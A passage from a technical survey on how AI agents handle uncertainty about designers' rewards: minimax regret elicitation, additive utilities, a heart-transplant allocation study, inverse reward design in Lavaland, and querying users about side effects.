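Some starting assumptions limit the shape of the utility as well as its range. Boutilier, Das and colleagues (2012), in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, studied a data centre where calculating the value of a single allocation takes a long simulation. They assume that extra resources never reduce a server's utility, so the utilities at two resource levels bound the utility at any level between them. Without this assumption, a few samples would put almost no limits on the utilities between them. In their example, two groups of clients share 20 units, and knowing each group's utility at 10, 15 and 20 units is enough to show that the first group should get between 10 and 15. They justify the assumption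 by pointing out that a manager can leave unwanted resources idle.

The certificate also depends on the state description. The lava square has its own reward even if nobody thought of lava. But if the state description does not record whether the vase is broken, no question to the designer can distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, and a policy with zero certified regret may break the vase.

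### Large boxes and small differences

A cautious designer might respond by starting with a very large box. This helps when the original bound was too tight, as in the lava example, but the size of a box is generally a poor guide to the range of behaviour it covers. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) show this with a small example in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same next state. Their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the candidates fill a square. Which action is better depends only on $r_1-r_2$. All candidates on a diagonal line where this difference is constant, such as (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.7), therefore rank all policies the same way.

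The same thing happens in larger problems because of *potential-based shaping*. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total a potential adds depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Liu and colleagues prove that any candidate set that includes every reward close enough to one of its members contains rewards that differ only in this way. A potential has one number per state, so Regan and Boutilier's random problems have 10 such directions among their 50 dimensions. Some of the 67.8% of interval length left at the end may therefore have been uncertainty that doesn't affect which policy is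 best.

A tiny box can also contain candidates that rank the actions differently. A square with sides of 0.01 centred on (0.5, 0.5) includes candidates that rank each action first, while all candidates on a strip where $r_1$ is always 0.1 above $r_2$ rank the same action first, however long the strip is.

These redundant directions can also slow training. In a grid world, Liu and colleagues found that each update in a standard search for the worst reward moved partly along them. Removing these directions led to a policy with a higher worst-case return. Because the method uses maximin, the proof fixes the starting state's potential at zero to remove the shift in value, a convention that minimax regret doesn't need.

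However wide the box is, an omitted feature still needs a new dimension.

### Fewer questions by fixing the attributes

The data-centre problem has 900 rewards, but they all come from 24 utility values and the penalty for taking resources away. Each server has 12 of these values, one for each combination of its demand, which has three levels, and its share of the resource, which runs from zero to three units. A designer who trusts this structure can ask about those numbers directly.

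The usual structure is an *additive utility*. Each outcome has attributes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and

$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,v_i(x_i).$$

Here $v_i$ scores the levels of one attribute from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much that attribute matters compared with the others. Questions about $v_i$ are easy because the person can consider one attribute and assume everything else stays the same. Only the $\lambda_i$ require the person to compare complete outcomes.

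Additivity rules out interactions, such as a large boot mattering more to someone travelling with a pram. *Generalized additive* utilities allow them by scoring small groups of attributes together, and one attribute can belong to several groups. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) mostly uses questions about a single group, with the attributes that could interfere fixed at reference levels. It then uses a few questions about complete outcomes to put the groups on a common scale.

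They tested this on a car-rental problem. With 26 attributes there are $6.1\times10^{10}$ possible cars, but the utility has 13 groups and only 378 parameters. Most of their questioning strategies reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Reducing it to zero required questions about complete outcomes. As in Regan and Boutilier's tests, the users were simulated.

Braziunas and Boutilier take the attributes and their grouping as given. Fixing these in advance reduces the number of questions needed by ruling out candidate utilities, possibly including the true one. Even when the list of attributes is complete, unlike those in the previous section, the grouping can omit an interaction between attributes. If a renter dislikes child seats only in two-door cars, and the model puts seats and doors in separate groups, no candidate can represent that preference. Questions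 about seats won't reveal it if the reference car always has four doors.

### Six objectives for heart transplants

Learning utilities by asking questions is impractical without some assumptions about their form. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that if two people's utilities can be any functions that never fall as an objective improves, the number of questions needed to find the outcome with the highest combined utility can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They therefore use an additive model with linear scores to study how the United States should allocate donor hearts.

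Earlier studies asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked about the results of a whole allocation policy and left the choice of patients to an optimiser. Working with clinical experts, they settled on six objectives: life-years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance each heart travels. Each question showed two hypothetical policies, each described by six figures, and participants could prefer either one or say it was too close to call.

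The program first asked up to 30 questions, each comparing a pair that the weights at the centre of the remaining polytope rated as equal, so each answer cut the polytope through the middle. If the answers didn't narrow the weights enough, the program then had participants rank small random samples from millions of possible profiles and discarded every profile the ranking ruled out. With error-free answers, the final weights are guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the true ones, measured as the distance between two vectors of length 1.

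Twenty-six people finished, after 39.8 questions on average and 74 at most. Another 22 gave up, typically early. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so the results don't represent patients or transplant staff. On average, the participants gave a weight of 0.37 to life-years gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and 0.04 to distance, but the weights varied widely between people.

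Each participant then answered 10 random questions that the program hadn't used for learning. The table gives the share of answers that the learned weights matched. The tolerance is how far the weights could favour the other option and still count as a match.

| Tolerance | All answers | Leaving out "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
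| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The learning phase allowed for errors of up to 0.01, but more than a fifth of the later answers were off by more than that. The 0.05 guarantee therefore applies better to an ideal respondent than to these people. The weights still predict their answers fairly well, especially when the two options are far apart.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy on them. In a simulation using records from April to December 2019, it achieved 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current rules. A simple policy that always maximised life-years gained reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the trade-offs the questions had measured.

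They also explain that they learn the weights, rather than stopping when regret is low, because a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. In the three-plan example, $t$ lies between 0.75 and 1 after the two answers above, and plan A has zero regret. If a new plan scores (9, 9), it is worth 9 at $t=0.75$ while A is worth 7.5, so A's max regret rises to 1.5, although the designer's answers haven't changed. Those answers settled the choice between A, B and C but left $t$ uncertain, and that uncertainty matters once the new plan is available. In heart allocation, the available options change with the supply of donors and with medical practice.

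Regret can yield a bound that carries over if the options include every possible direction of trade-off. With weight vectors of length 1 and non-negative entries, the max regret of choosing $\hat u$ is then

$$MR(\hat u)=\tfrac12\max_{u\in U}\lVert\hat u-u\rVert^2.$$

Getting within 0.05 of the true weights means reducing this regret to 0.00125. In simulations with six objectives, the two-phase method reached that accuracy with fewer questions than a regret-based method. The comparison required the regret-based method to learn everything about the weights, which Regan and Boutilier designed their method to avoid.

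Accurate weights carry over only to options that differ on the same six objectives. For example, the organ allocation scoring system under consideration in the United States can give priority to children, but none of the six objectives does. This omission made no difference in the simulation, which included only adults. It could matter a great deal if the same weights were used for a policy that also covered children, even though they would still be within 0.05 of the truth on the six objectives.

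### Whether the answers can reveal an omission

Suppose the true utility is $w\cdot\phi+v\,\psi$, where $\phi$ contains the listed features and $\psi$ is an omitted one. A question describes two options only by their listed features, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. If the designer assumes that $\psi$ is the same for both, it cancels, and the answer depends only on $w\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_2)$. If the designer instead guesses $\psi$ as a weighted sum of the listed features, $c\cdot\phi$, the answers fit the weights $w+vc$ perfectly. Some candidate explains every answer in both cases, but in the second case the learned weights are right only as long as the designer's guess about $\psi$ is right.

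When the intervals are independent, the designer's answers cannot contradict each other. Each question concerns one reward, and either answer leaves half of that reward's interval, so the candidate set never becomes empty. Even random answers would produce a valid-looking box and, after enough questions, a certificate.

Comparisons between real options can reveal that something is wrong, though not which feature is missing. Suppose the designer sees two plans in action, one scoring (7, 7) on the listed features and causing damage, the other scoring (6, 6) and causing none, and prefers the second. No pair of non-negative weights ranks the second plan higher, so the candidate set is empty after one answer. A feature may be missing, but the designer may also have made a mistake or changed their mind, or the listed features may combine in a way the model doesn't allow. Asking again helps to separate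 these explanations. Careless mistakes should vary, while an omitted feature or a missing interaction should produce the same contradiction each time.

A tolerance for errors in the designer's answers can hide evidence of an omission. Zilberstein and colleagues take a preference for one option to mean only that the other is better by no more than some amount $\delta$. In the damage example, the weights sum to 1, so every candidate rates the first plan exactly 1 higher than the second. With a tolerance of 1, the designer's preference for the second plan rules out no candidates, even if the damage makes the first plan 19 worse. Some tolerance is necessary with human respondents, but a designer who keeps increasing it until the contradictions stop may be discarding the only evidence that something was omitted.

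Half of the participants in the heart-transplant study also explained at least one choice in their own words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations to language models to see whether they could predict the later answers better than the learned weights. The best language model reached 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the weights. This supports the additive model for trade-offs among the six objectives, but it doesn't test whether the six are complete, because the questions described each policy by the same six figures. Participants could name a seventh objective only in their explanations.

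## A posterior inferred from the reward the designer wrote

Most designers write a reward, watch how the agent behaves in a few environments, and revise the reward until the behaviour looks right, rather than answer a long series of questions. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the agent treats the resulting proxy reward as evidence about the true utility instead of as its definition.

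The engineer who forgot about lava had only considered maps of dirt and grass. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the missing penalty is not evidence that she thinks lava is harmless. Her proxy is evidence of how she values dirt relative to grass, because a different trade-off between them could have changed the robot's route. The agent therefore needs to know which environments the designer had in mind to interpret her proxy.

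### From the proxy to a posterior

Suppose the designer writes proxy weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the feature totals that the robot collects on average in $\tilde M$ when it plans with $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with true weights $w$ is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training scores well under $w$:

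$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\int\exp\left(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi(v)\right)dv.$$

The integral covers every proxy $v$ that she could have written. The number $\beta$ represents her skill. At zero, she picks proxies at random and they carry no information, while a large $\beta$ means that she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true weights:

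$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The posterior depends on the proxy only through the behaviour the proxy produces in training, so two proxies that produce the same training behaviour give the same posterior.

The normalizing constant $Z(w)$ measures how well the designer could have done with other proxies. Without it, the candidates that fit best would be those that give a high reward to everything. It is also the hard part to compute, because each proxy in the integral requires the robot to solve a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. *Sample-Z* replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of proxies. It worked better when the sample included the candidate $w$ itself. *MaxEnt-Z* integrates over trajectories $\xi$ instead of proxies:

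$$Z(w)\approx\left(\int\exp\left(w\cdot\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in training under the proxy, then updates as though it had watched an expert do that $\beta$ times.

### Why an unseen feature keeps its prior

Let feature $k$ be the number of lava squares that the robot crosses, and suppose that its total is some constant $c$ for every trajectory in the training environment. Without lava, $c=0$. Writing $w_{-k}$ for all the other weights,

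$$w\cdot\tilde\phi(v)=w_{-k}\cdot\tilde\phi_{-k}(v)+w_k c.$$

The factor $\exp(\beta w_k c)$ appears in the numerator of the likelihood and in every term of $Z(w)$, so it cancels. What remains doesn't contain $w_k$, and therefore

$$P(w_k\mid w_{-k},\tilde w,\tilde M)=P(w_k\mid w_{-k}).$$

Given the other weights, the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. This would still be true with a more skilled designer or with more maps that contain no lava.

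The same algebra applies to features that always agree. If two sensors give identical readings throughout training, then $w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2=(w_1+w_2)\phi_1$, so the proxy gives the robot information only about the sum of the two weights.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target. The short route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the detour takes seven steps on dirt. Each step subtracts 1 from the true utility, and each grass square subtracts a further 1 or 3, with equal prior probability. The short route is then worth −6 or −10, and the detour is worth −7. The designer's proxy makes the robot take the detour. With $\beta=1$ and half of all possible proxies leading to each route, the chance of getting a proxy that favours the detour is 27% if the grass penalty is 1 and 95% if it is 3. The probability that the penalty is 3 therefore rises from 50% to 78%.

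The robot also has a prior on lava, which might be worth −10, 0 or 10 per square, each with probability one third. These probabilities do not change. On the test map, the robot can take the detour again or use a three-step shortcut across one lava square.

| Plan | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
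| Shortcut | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 | 6 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut. Its posterior correctly reflects that it knows nothing about lava, but the possible values average to zero, the same weight lava had in the designer's careless proxy. Minimax regret also favours the shortcut, because the robot would regret missing lava worth 10 more than crossing lava worth −10. If the robot can randomise, minimax regret sends it across the lava 70% of the time. Only the worst-case rule keeps it on the detour. Inverse reward design stops the robot from being falsely confident about lava, but whether the robot avoids lava depends on the prior and the planning rule.

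### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in four versions of a grid world they call Lavaland. The true utility rewards reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

| Version | What the robot perceives | What can go wrong at test |
|---|---|---|
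| Lava indicator | One feature for each terrain, including lava | The proxy was written without lava in mind |
| Two sensors | Three terrain features from each sensor | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers, distributed differently for each terrain | A reward fitted to the three safe terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier outputs | The same numbers, which a classifier sorts into dirt, grass or target | The classifier labels a lava square as the target |

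In the first two versions, the researchers drew the proxy at random. In the other two, the designer values the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. For the raw observations, they fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three safe terrains, and for the classifier, they put the designer's values directly on its outputs.

The measure was the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava. Even at 5% of the map, lava is hard to miss by luck. If the lava squares were scattered independently, a ten-square path that ignored them would hit at least one about 40% of the time. (The real maps group similar squares together, so this is only a rough guide.)

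Compared with a robot that took the proxy literally, the robot that used the posterior avoided lava when it had an indicator and went less often onto squares where the two sensors disagreed. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, though on a different scale. Every method did much worse with classifier outputs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the shares only in a bar chart, with no percentages in the text, so the direction of these results is clearer than their size.

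They explain the classifier result as follows. The literal robot does worse because the classifier has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. The inference does worse because it has to find a linear reward that explains behaviour planned on terrain that had already been classified, and classification is nonlinear.

In every success, the designer had overlooked lava, but the candidate set still included utilities that penalise it. This is obvious when the robot has a lava indicator, but it is also true with raw observations. Nobody built a lava detector in that case, yet lava produces a different pattern in the 50 numbers, so some linear combinations of them penalise it. These combinations do as well in training as the proxy does, so they remain plausible and a cautious planner takes them into account.

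### When no candidate can penalise lava

Enough evidence can make a candidate with a prior probability of one in a million the most probable, but a candidate with a prior probability of zero stays outside the posterior's support whatever the evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own example of a bad representation, terrain encoded as red, green and blue values, shows how much harm this can do. In their pictures of Lavaland, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. With pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so any linear reward $r$ on the colour values satisfies

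$$r(\text{lava})=r(\text{target})-r(\text{grass}).$$

If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava is worth 1.2. Every candidate that assigns a positive value to the target and a negative value to grass must value lava even more than the target. Worst-case planning cannot help, because lava is still the best choice under the worst of these candidates. The camera detects red, but no candidate can use it to penalise lava separately from the other terrains. More training on grass and targets would make the robot more confident in the wrong value.

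Approximations can shrink the support further. The planner in Lavaland uses a finite sample of weights from the posterior, so it can guard only against possibilities in that sample. For example, it can't guard against lava unless some of the sampled weights penalize it.

### Planning for the worst case

Given sampled weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the planner can take the worst case once for a whole trajectory, or separately at each step:

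$$\max_{\xi}\min_i\;w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\xi}\sum_{t}\min_i\;w_i\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

The step-by-step version lets an adversary change the utility at every step, which Regan and Boutilier ruled out because a designer has only one utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found it substantially more robust, and think this is because their sample is small. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of heavily penalising each of three unfamiliar terrains, independently of the others. Only about one candidate in a thousand penalises all three, so a sample of 100 probably doesn't include one. The step-by-step version makes up for this because it can penalise all three terrains by using a different candidate for each.

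Both versions also depend on a reference point, as maximin did with the three plans. In the lava example, if every value is measured against the shortcut, the shortcut is always worth 0 and the detour is worth −14 at worst, so a robot following the worst-case rule now crosses the lava. The rule chooses whichever option serves as the reference unless another option scores higher under every candidate.

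Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three references:

- The robot's starting state. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is.
- The average feature totals from training. The robot then falls back on behaviour that resembles what the designer approved.
- The logarithm of $\int\exp(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, calculated separately for each candidate. This adjusts for how much reward is available under that candidate.

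The third option is close to minimax regret because the best trajectories dominate the integral. It too would choose the shortcut in the lava example. The training totals worked best in a preliminary comparison. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like one it had taken before. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. A designer who uses this method therefore also supplies a reference policy, whose quality matters most when the robot is least certain.

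A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would want, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the lava example, a robot that takes the detour loses 14 if the strange square turns out to be valuable. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) calls this problem "blindness to success". It compares worst-case planning with a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected reward, and finds that a small multiple gives the best balance. Liampas notes that with a very large multiple, the robot may choose an action known to be harmful over a good one whose value is uncertain.

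### More evidence about the same features

One way to reduce this cost is to collect more than one proxy. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, without worrying about whether it works in the others. They treat the proxies as independent given the true utility, so the likelihoods multiply:

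$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i).$$

They tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of the advantage came from environments that contained only some of the features. With five types of terrain, writing separate rewards worked best when each map had three or four of them.

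Ratner and colleagues also found that an easy design problem can provide little evidence about the true reward. If many rewards produce the right behaviour in an environment, the designer quickly finds one, but any of the others could be the true one. Regret was highest when many rewards worked in each environment and many also worked in all of them.

These experiments can't show what happens when the designer forgets a feature, because participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce and had a slider for every feature. The robot then planned with the posterior mean, so a feature absent from every environment would affect its behaviour only through the prior mean.

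Multiplying likelihoods can also produce a confident but meaningless posterior when the proxies conflict. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* explains that every candidate is then very unlikely under at least one proxy, so the posterior comes from normalising tiny likelihoods. Its alternative, multitask inverse reward design, simulates a mixture of the behaviours that two input rewards produce and infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Optimising any reward in the resulting posterior is never worse, under the true reward, than following the worse of the two inputs. The proof relies on comparing behaviours by their feature totals, so this bound doesn't apply to a true reward that depends on something else.

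The paper's cooking example shows how restrictive such a posterior can be. A robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One input reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. If both high numbers are mistakes, pasta is the best choice. The method excludes that case because neither input leads to pasta, so the robot makes dough. A variant that mixes the inputs feature by feature includes that case, and the robot saves the flour. The variant is safer if the inputs are wrong, but it makes less progress if one of them is right. Both versions use only the features in the input rewards.

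Even a perfect proxy shows only which behaviour is best in training, not how the designer ranks the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by asking the designer to choose from small sets of rewards. In the paper's example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the best option is a nonstop daytime flight for $7, and a proxy that scores only price and stops selects it. The program then offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One selects an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. Her choice of the first shows that she dislikes flying overnight, even though she would buy neither flight.

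In tests with simulated designers and 20 features, small, randomly chosen queries led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions for their expected information improved the results further. Mindermann and colleagues say their method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. It works for the overnight flight because one was available in training, but it wouldn't work for lava because every reward in the query would lead to the same result, no lava.

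They also tested what happens when the candidate utilities have the wrong functional form. The designer's true utility depended on products of features, while the queries used only simple linear rewards. With candidates that included the products, the program could still learn the true utility from those queries. When it wrongly assumed a linear true utility, it ended up with little uncertainty about which linear candidate fit best, but high regret in new environments.

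### Showing the designer new environments

If lava never appears in training, the obvious remedy is to show the designer a map with lava. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot propose the next environment. After each proxy, the program searches a large collection for the environment $M$ whose new proxy $\tilde w$ should reduce its uncertainty the most:

$$\max_M\;\left\{H(w\mid\text{past proxies})-\mathbb{E}\left[H(w\mid\text{past proxies},\tilde w,M)\right]\right\}.$$

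Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the posterior is. The designer sees what behavior her current reward produces in the proposed environment and revises the reward.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car changing lanes, with six features such as speed, control effort and distance to other cars. Fourteen robotics experts from their university designed rewards for it. The proposed environments led to fewer violations of seven criteria, including collisions and leaving the road, than random environments or ones that looked difficult. Some of the most useful proposals didn't look difficult. In one, the current reward caused a crash on a fairly empty road with two other cars. Other proposals revealed near misses that broke none of the seven criteria, so a search for violations would not have found them.

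The program proposes environments where its candidates disagree, which makes it good at finding features the designer overlooked. It cannot deliberately search for a feature that all the candidates omit. If two environments differ only in such a feature, each candidate predicts the same behaviour in both, and the expected information gain is equal. The designer may still notice the problem if the environment happens to come up, since she watches the behaviour and judges it herself. He and Dragan add that their method works best if the collection of environments includes everything the robot will meet after deployment. Otherwise, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

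When the designer notices that a feature is missing, she can add it. The program then extends every candidate by one weight, calculates the new feature's value for the behavior each earlier proxy produced, and works out the posterior again from all the proxies. This is one of the few ways in this line of work for an omitted feature to enter the candidate set, and it depends entirely on a person noticing the omission. If an earlier proxy led the car close to cyclists and the designer accepted it, the program also treats this as evidence that she doesn't mind being close to cyclists. That inference is reasonable if she was watching the cyclists at the time, but misleading if she only thought of them later.

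Liampas extends the active method to environments that the robot collects while in use. The robot stores them in batches, and the designer answers the same query separately for each environment in a batch. Each update uses one answer in one environment. In his simulations, the program found the true reward after 10 to 30 updates. When each batch added new features, the robot reached optimal performance after about 40 updates.

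This result supports the claim that the method adapts to new features, but only in a limited sense. The "new" features already had places in the weight vector, and Liampas held their values at zero in the earlier environments. As in the derivation above, their weights kept their prior until the features appeared, and then the robot learned them. Liampas was therefore testing overlooked features. The robot could not have learned a weight for a feature with no place in the vector.

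### Recent alternatives to a fixed posterior

Some recent methods handle unfamiliar situations without planning for the worst case. *GIFT* (2026) keeps the learned linear reward and its features fixed when a robot meets new objects. A language model infers what the person was trying to achieve, and the robot matches each new state to a training state that is equivalent for that purpose. A good match avoids the pot-of-gold problem, because the robot can use something unfamiliar instead of staying away from it. But if the robot matched lava to dirt, it would evaluate lava as dirt, and a cautious planner would have no uncertainty to act on.

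*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the written proxy and adds a correction learned from people's choices between trajectories. Some trajectories come from a reference policy, such as an earlier controller, so that people can compare them with what the proxy leads to. Where the proxy already agrees with a person's choice, the method pushes the correction towards zero. This reduces the amount of feedback needed, but a proxy can agree for the wrong reason. If the route through lava is also the longer one, a proxy that only counts steps ranks the two routes correctly, and the comparison does not reveal the missing penalty. The method weakens this push during learning so that it can still recover when the proxy violates the method's assumptions.

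More recent theory also allows for imperfect evidence. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an expert whose behaviour matches a reward slightly different from the true one. It proves that the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's behaviour does. Both rewards must belong to the same parametrised class, so the result covers slightly wrong weights but not a feature outside the class.

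*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) allows the true reward to be any function that gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, not just a weighted sum of listed features. The definition of an outcome still limits what the reward can depend on. If the outcome records only where the robot ends up, no reward in the set can penalise the robot for breaking things on the way. The paper also assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward, whereas inverse reward design uses the training environment to explain why the designer wrote the proxy she did.

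## Treating every feature of the world model as possibly valued

In the lava example, the robot stayed off the lava only when its planning rule was cautious enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests putting the caution into the prior instead, by assuming that a random change to the environment is more likely to be bad than good. This assumption covers anything the agent can represent, so nobody has to list what the designer cares about. The candidate utilities then come from the agent's *world model*, its description of the possible states of the world and how actions change them.

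### Asking before changing anything

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office that contains doors, boxes and a carpet. Its world model describes each state by a list of features, such as the robot's position, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The robot knows exactly how its actions change these features, but not which changes the user minds. It sorts the features into *free* features, which it may change; *locked* features, which it must not change; and *unknown* features. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission to change it.

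The planner is a linear program that chooses an occupancy measure $\mu$ with the highest total reward, subject to one extra constraint:

$$\mu(s,a)=0\quad\text{if any locked or unknown feature has a different value in } s \text{ than at the start.}$$

Zhang and colleagues don't describe this as a candidate set, but it is equivalent to one. For each set $L$ of unknown features, let

$$u_L(\pi)=\begin{cases}\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a) & \text{if } \pi \text{ never changes a feature in } L,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

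With $n$ unknown features there are $2^n$ candidate utilities, and the constrained plan is the maximin choice across them. A vase the user forgot to mention is protected under half of the candidates, which is enough to keep the robot away from it.

These candidates are crude because each one either rules out a change completely or gives it no weight. None can represent a user who slightly minds a dirty carpet but would accept it for an earlier arrival. Such a user has to call the change either forbidden or permitted. The candidates also share the same reward $r$ for everything else, so an error in $r$ that doesn't involve an unknown feature goes uncorrected.

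### Choosing the questions

Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. Four useful routes through the office change something. The step counts below and the last route are illustrative.

| Route to the switch | Steps | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 6 | Carpet |
| Past box 1 | 9 | Box 1, door 2 |
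| Past box 2 | 10 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Around all the boxes | 12 | Door 2 |
| The long way round | 20 | None |

The search for relevant features works as follows:

1. Plan as though every unknown feature were free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. Lock the carpet and plan again. The best route now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
3. Lock other combinations of the features found so far, planning each time, until every combination has been covered and no new feature appears.

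The search finds four relevant features: the carpet, two boxes and a door. The office also has a third box and another door, but the robot would leave them alone whatever the user said, so it never asks about them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the search finds every policy that is best under some combination of answers. It can also skip combinations whose best policy it already knows, which are 11 of the 16 here.

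Now suppose that the robot already has a safe route and may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most $k$ features. Let $C(\pi)$ be the unknown features that policy $\pi$ changes, and let $V(F)$ be the value of the best policy if only the unknown features in $F$ are free. The max regret of asking about a set $Q$ is

$$MR(Q)=\max_{\pi:\,|C(\pi)|\le k}\;\left\{u(\pi)-V\big(Q\cap C(\pi)\big)\right\},$$

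where $u(\pi)$ is the policy's value under $r$. An adversary picks a policy and makes exactly the features it needs free. The robot can use only those it asked about.

If regret is counted in steps and $k=1$, the worst case for asking about the carpet is that it is locked and door 2 is free. The robot then takes 20 steps when it could have taken 12 by asking about door 2, a regret of 8. Asking about door 2 could lead to a regret of 14, because the carpet route might have been available. The robot therefore asks about the carpet. With $k=2$, it asks about the carpet and door 2, and its max regret falls to 3. Any other pair has a max regret of at least 11.

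Unlike the bound queries on rewards, the robot chooses these questions by comparing them with others it could have asked. The regret from a badly chosen question is a loss of speed. The question can't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only what the user has permitted. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use approximations to find questions in larger problems without weakening the safety rule.

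The experiments used a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, each of which the user might or might not want kept clean. The left column and top row had no carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. The 1,500 trials measured computing time and max regret, with regret rescaled so that the best possible question scored 0 and a useless one scored 1. The algorithm always matched an exhaustive search and ran faster. A greedy rule did nearly as well for small $k$ but fell behind as $k$ grew. The algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. The choice of which features to ask about mattered less when very few were relevant or when the robot could ask about almost all of them.

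*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) later dealt with the case where every route changes at least one feature that the robot isn't sure it may change. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It has a probability that each feature is free to change and tries to minimise the expected number of questions. In one example, both routes change feature 1, while one also changes feature 2 and the other feature 3. The probabilities of being free are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. Starting with the features most likely to be free takes 2.24.

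Finding a safe policy and proving that none exists can both be treated as covering problems. The robot has proved that no safe policy exists once every route contains a locked feature. It has found a safe policy once every minimal set of features that could block all the routes contains a free one. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, two rules that favour questions making progress on both problems needed close to the fewest possible questions. Computing the best questions exactly took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule. Neither paper tested real users, who might not know whether they mind a change until they see it.

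### When every plan changes something

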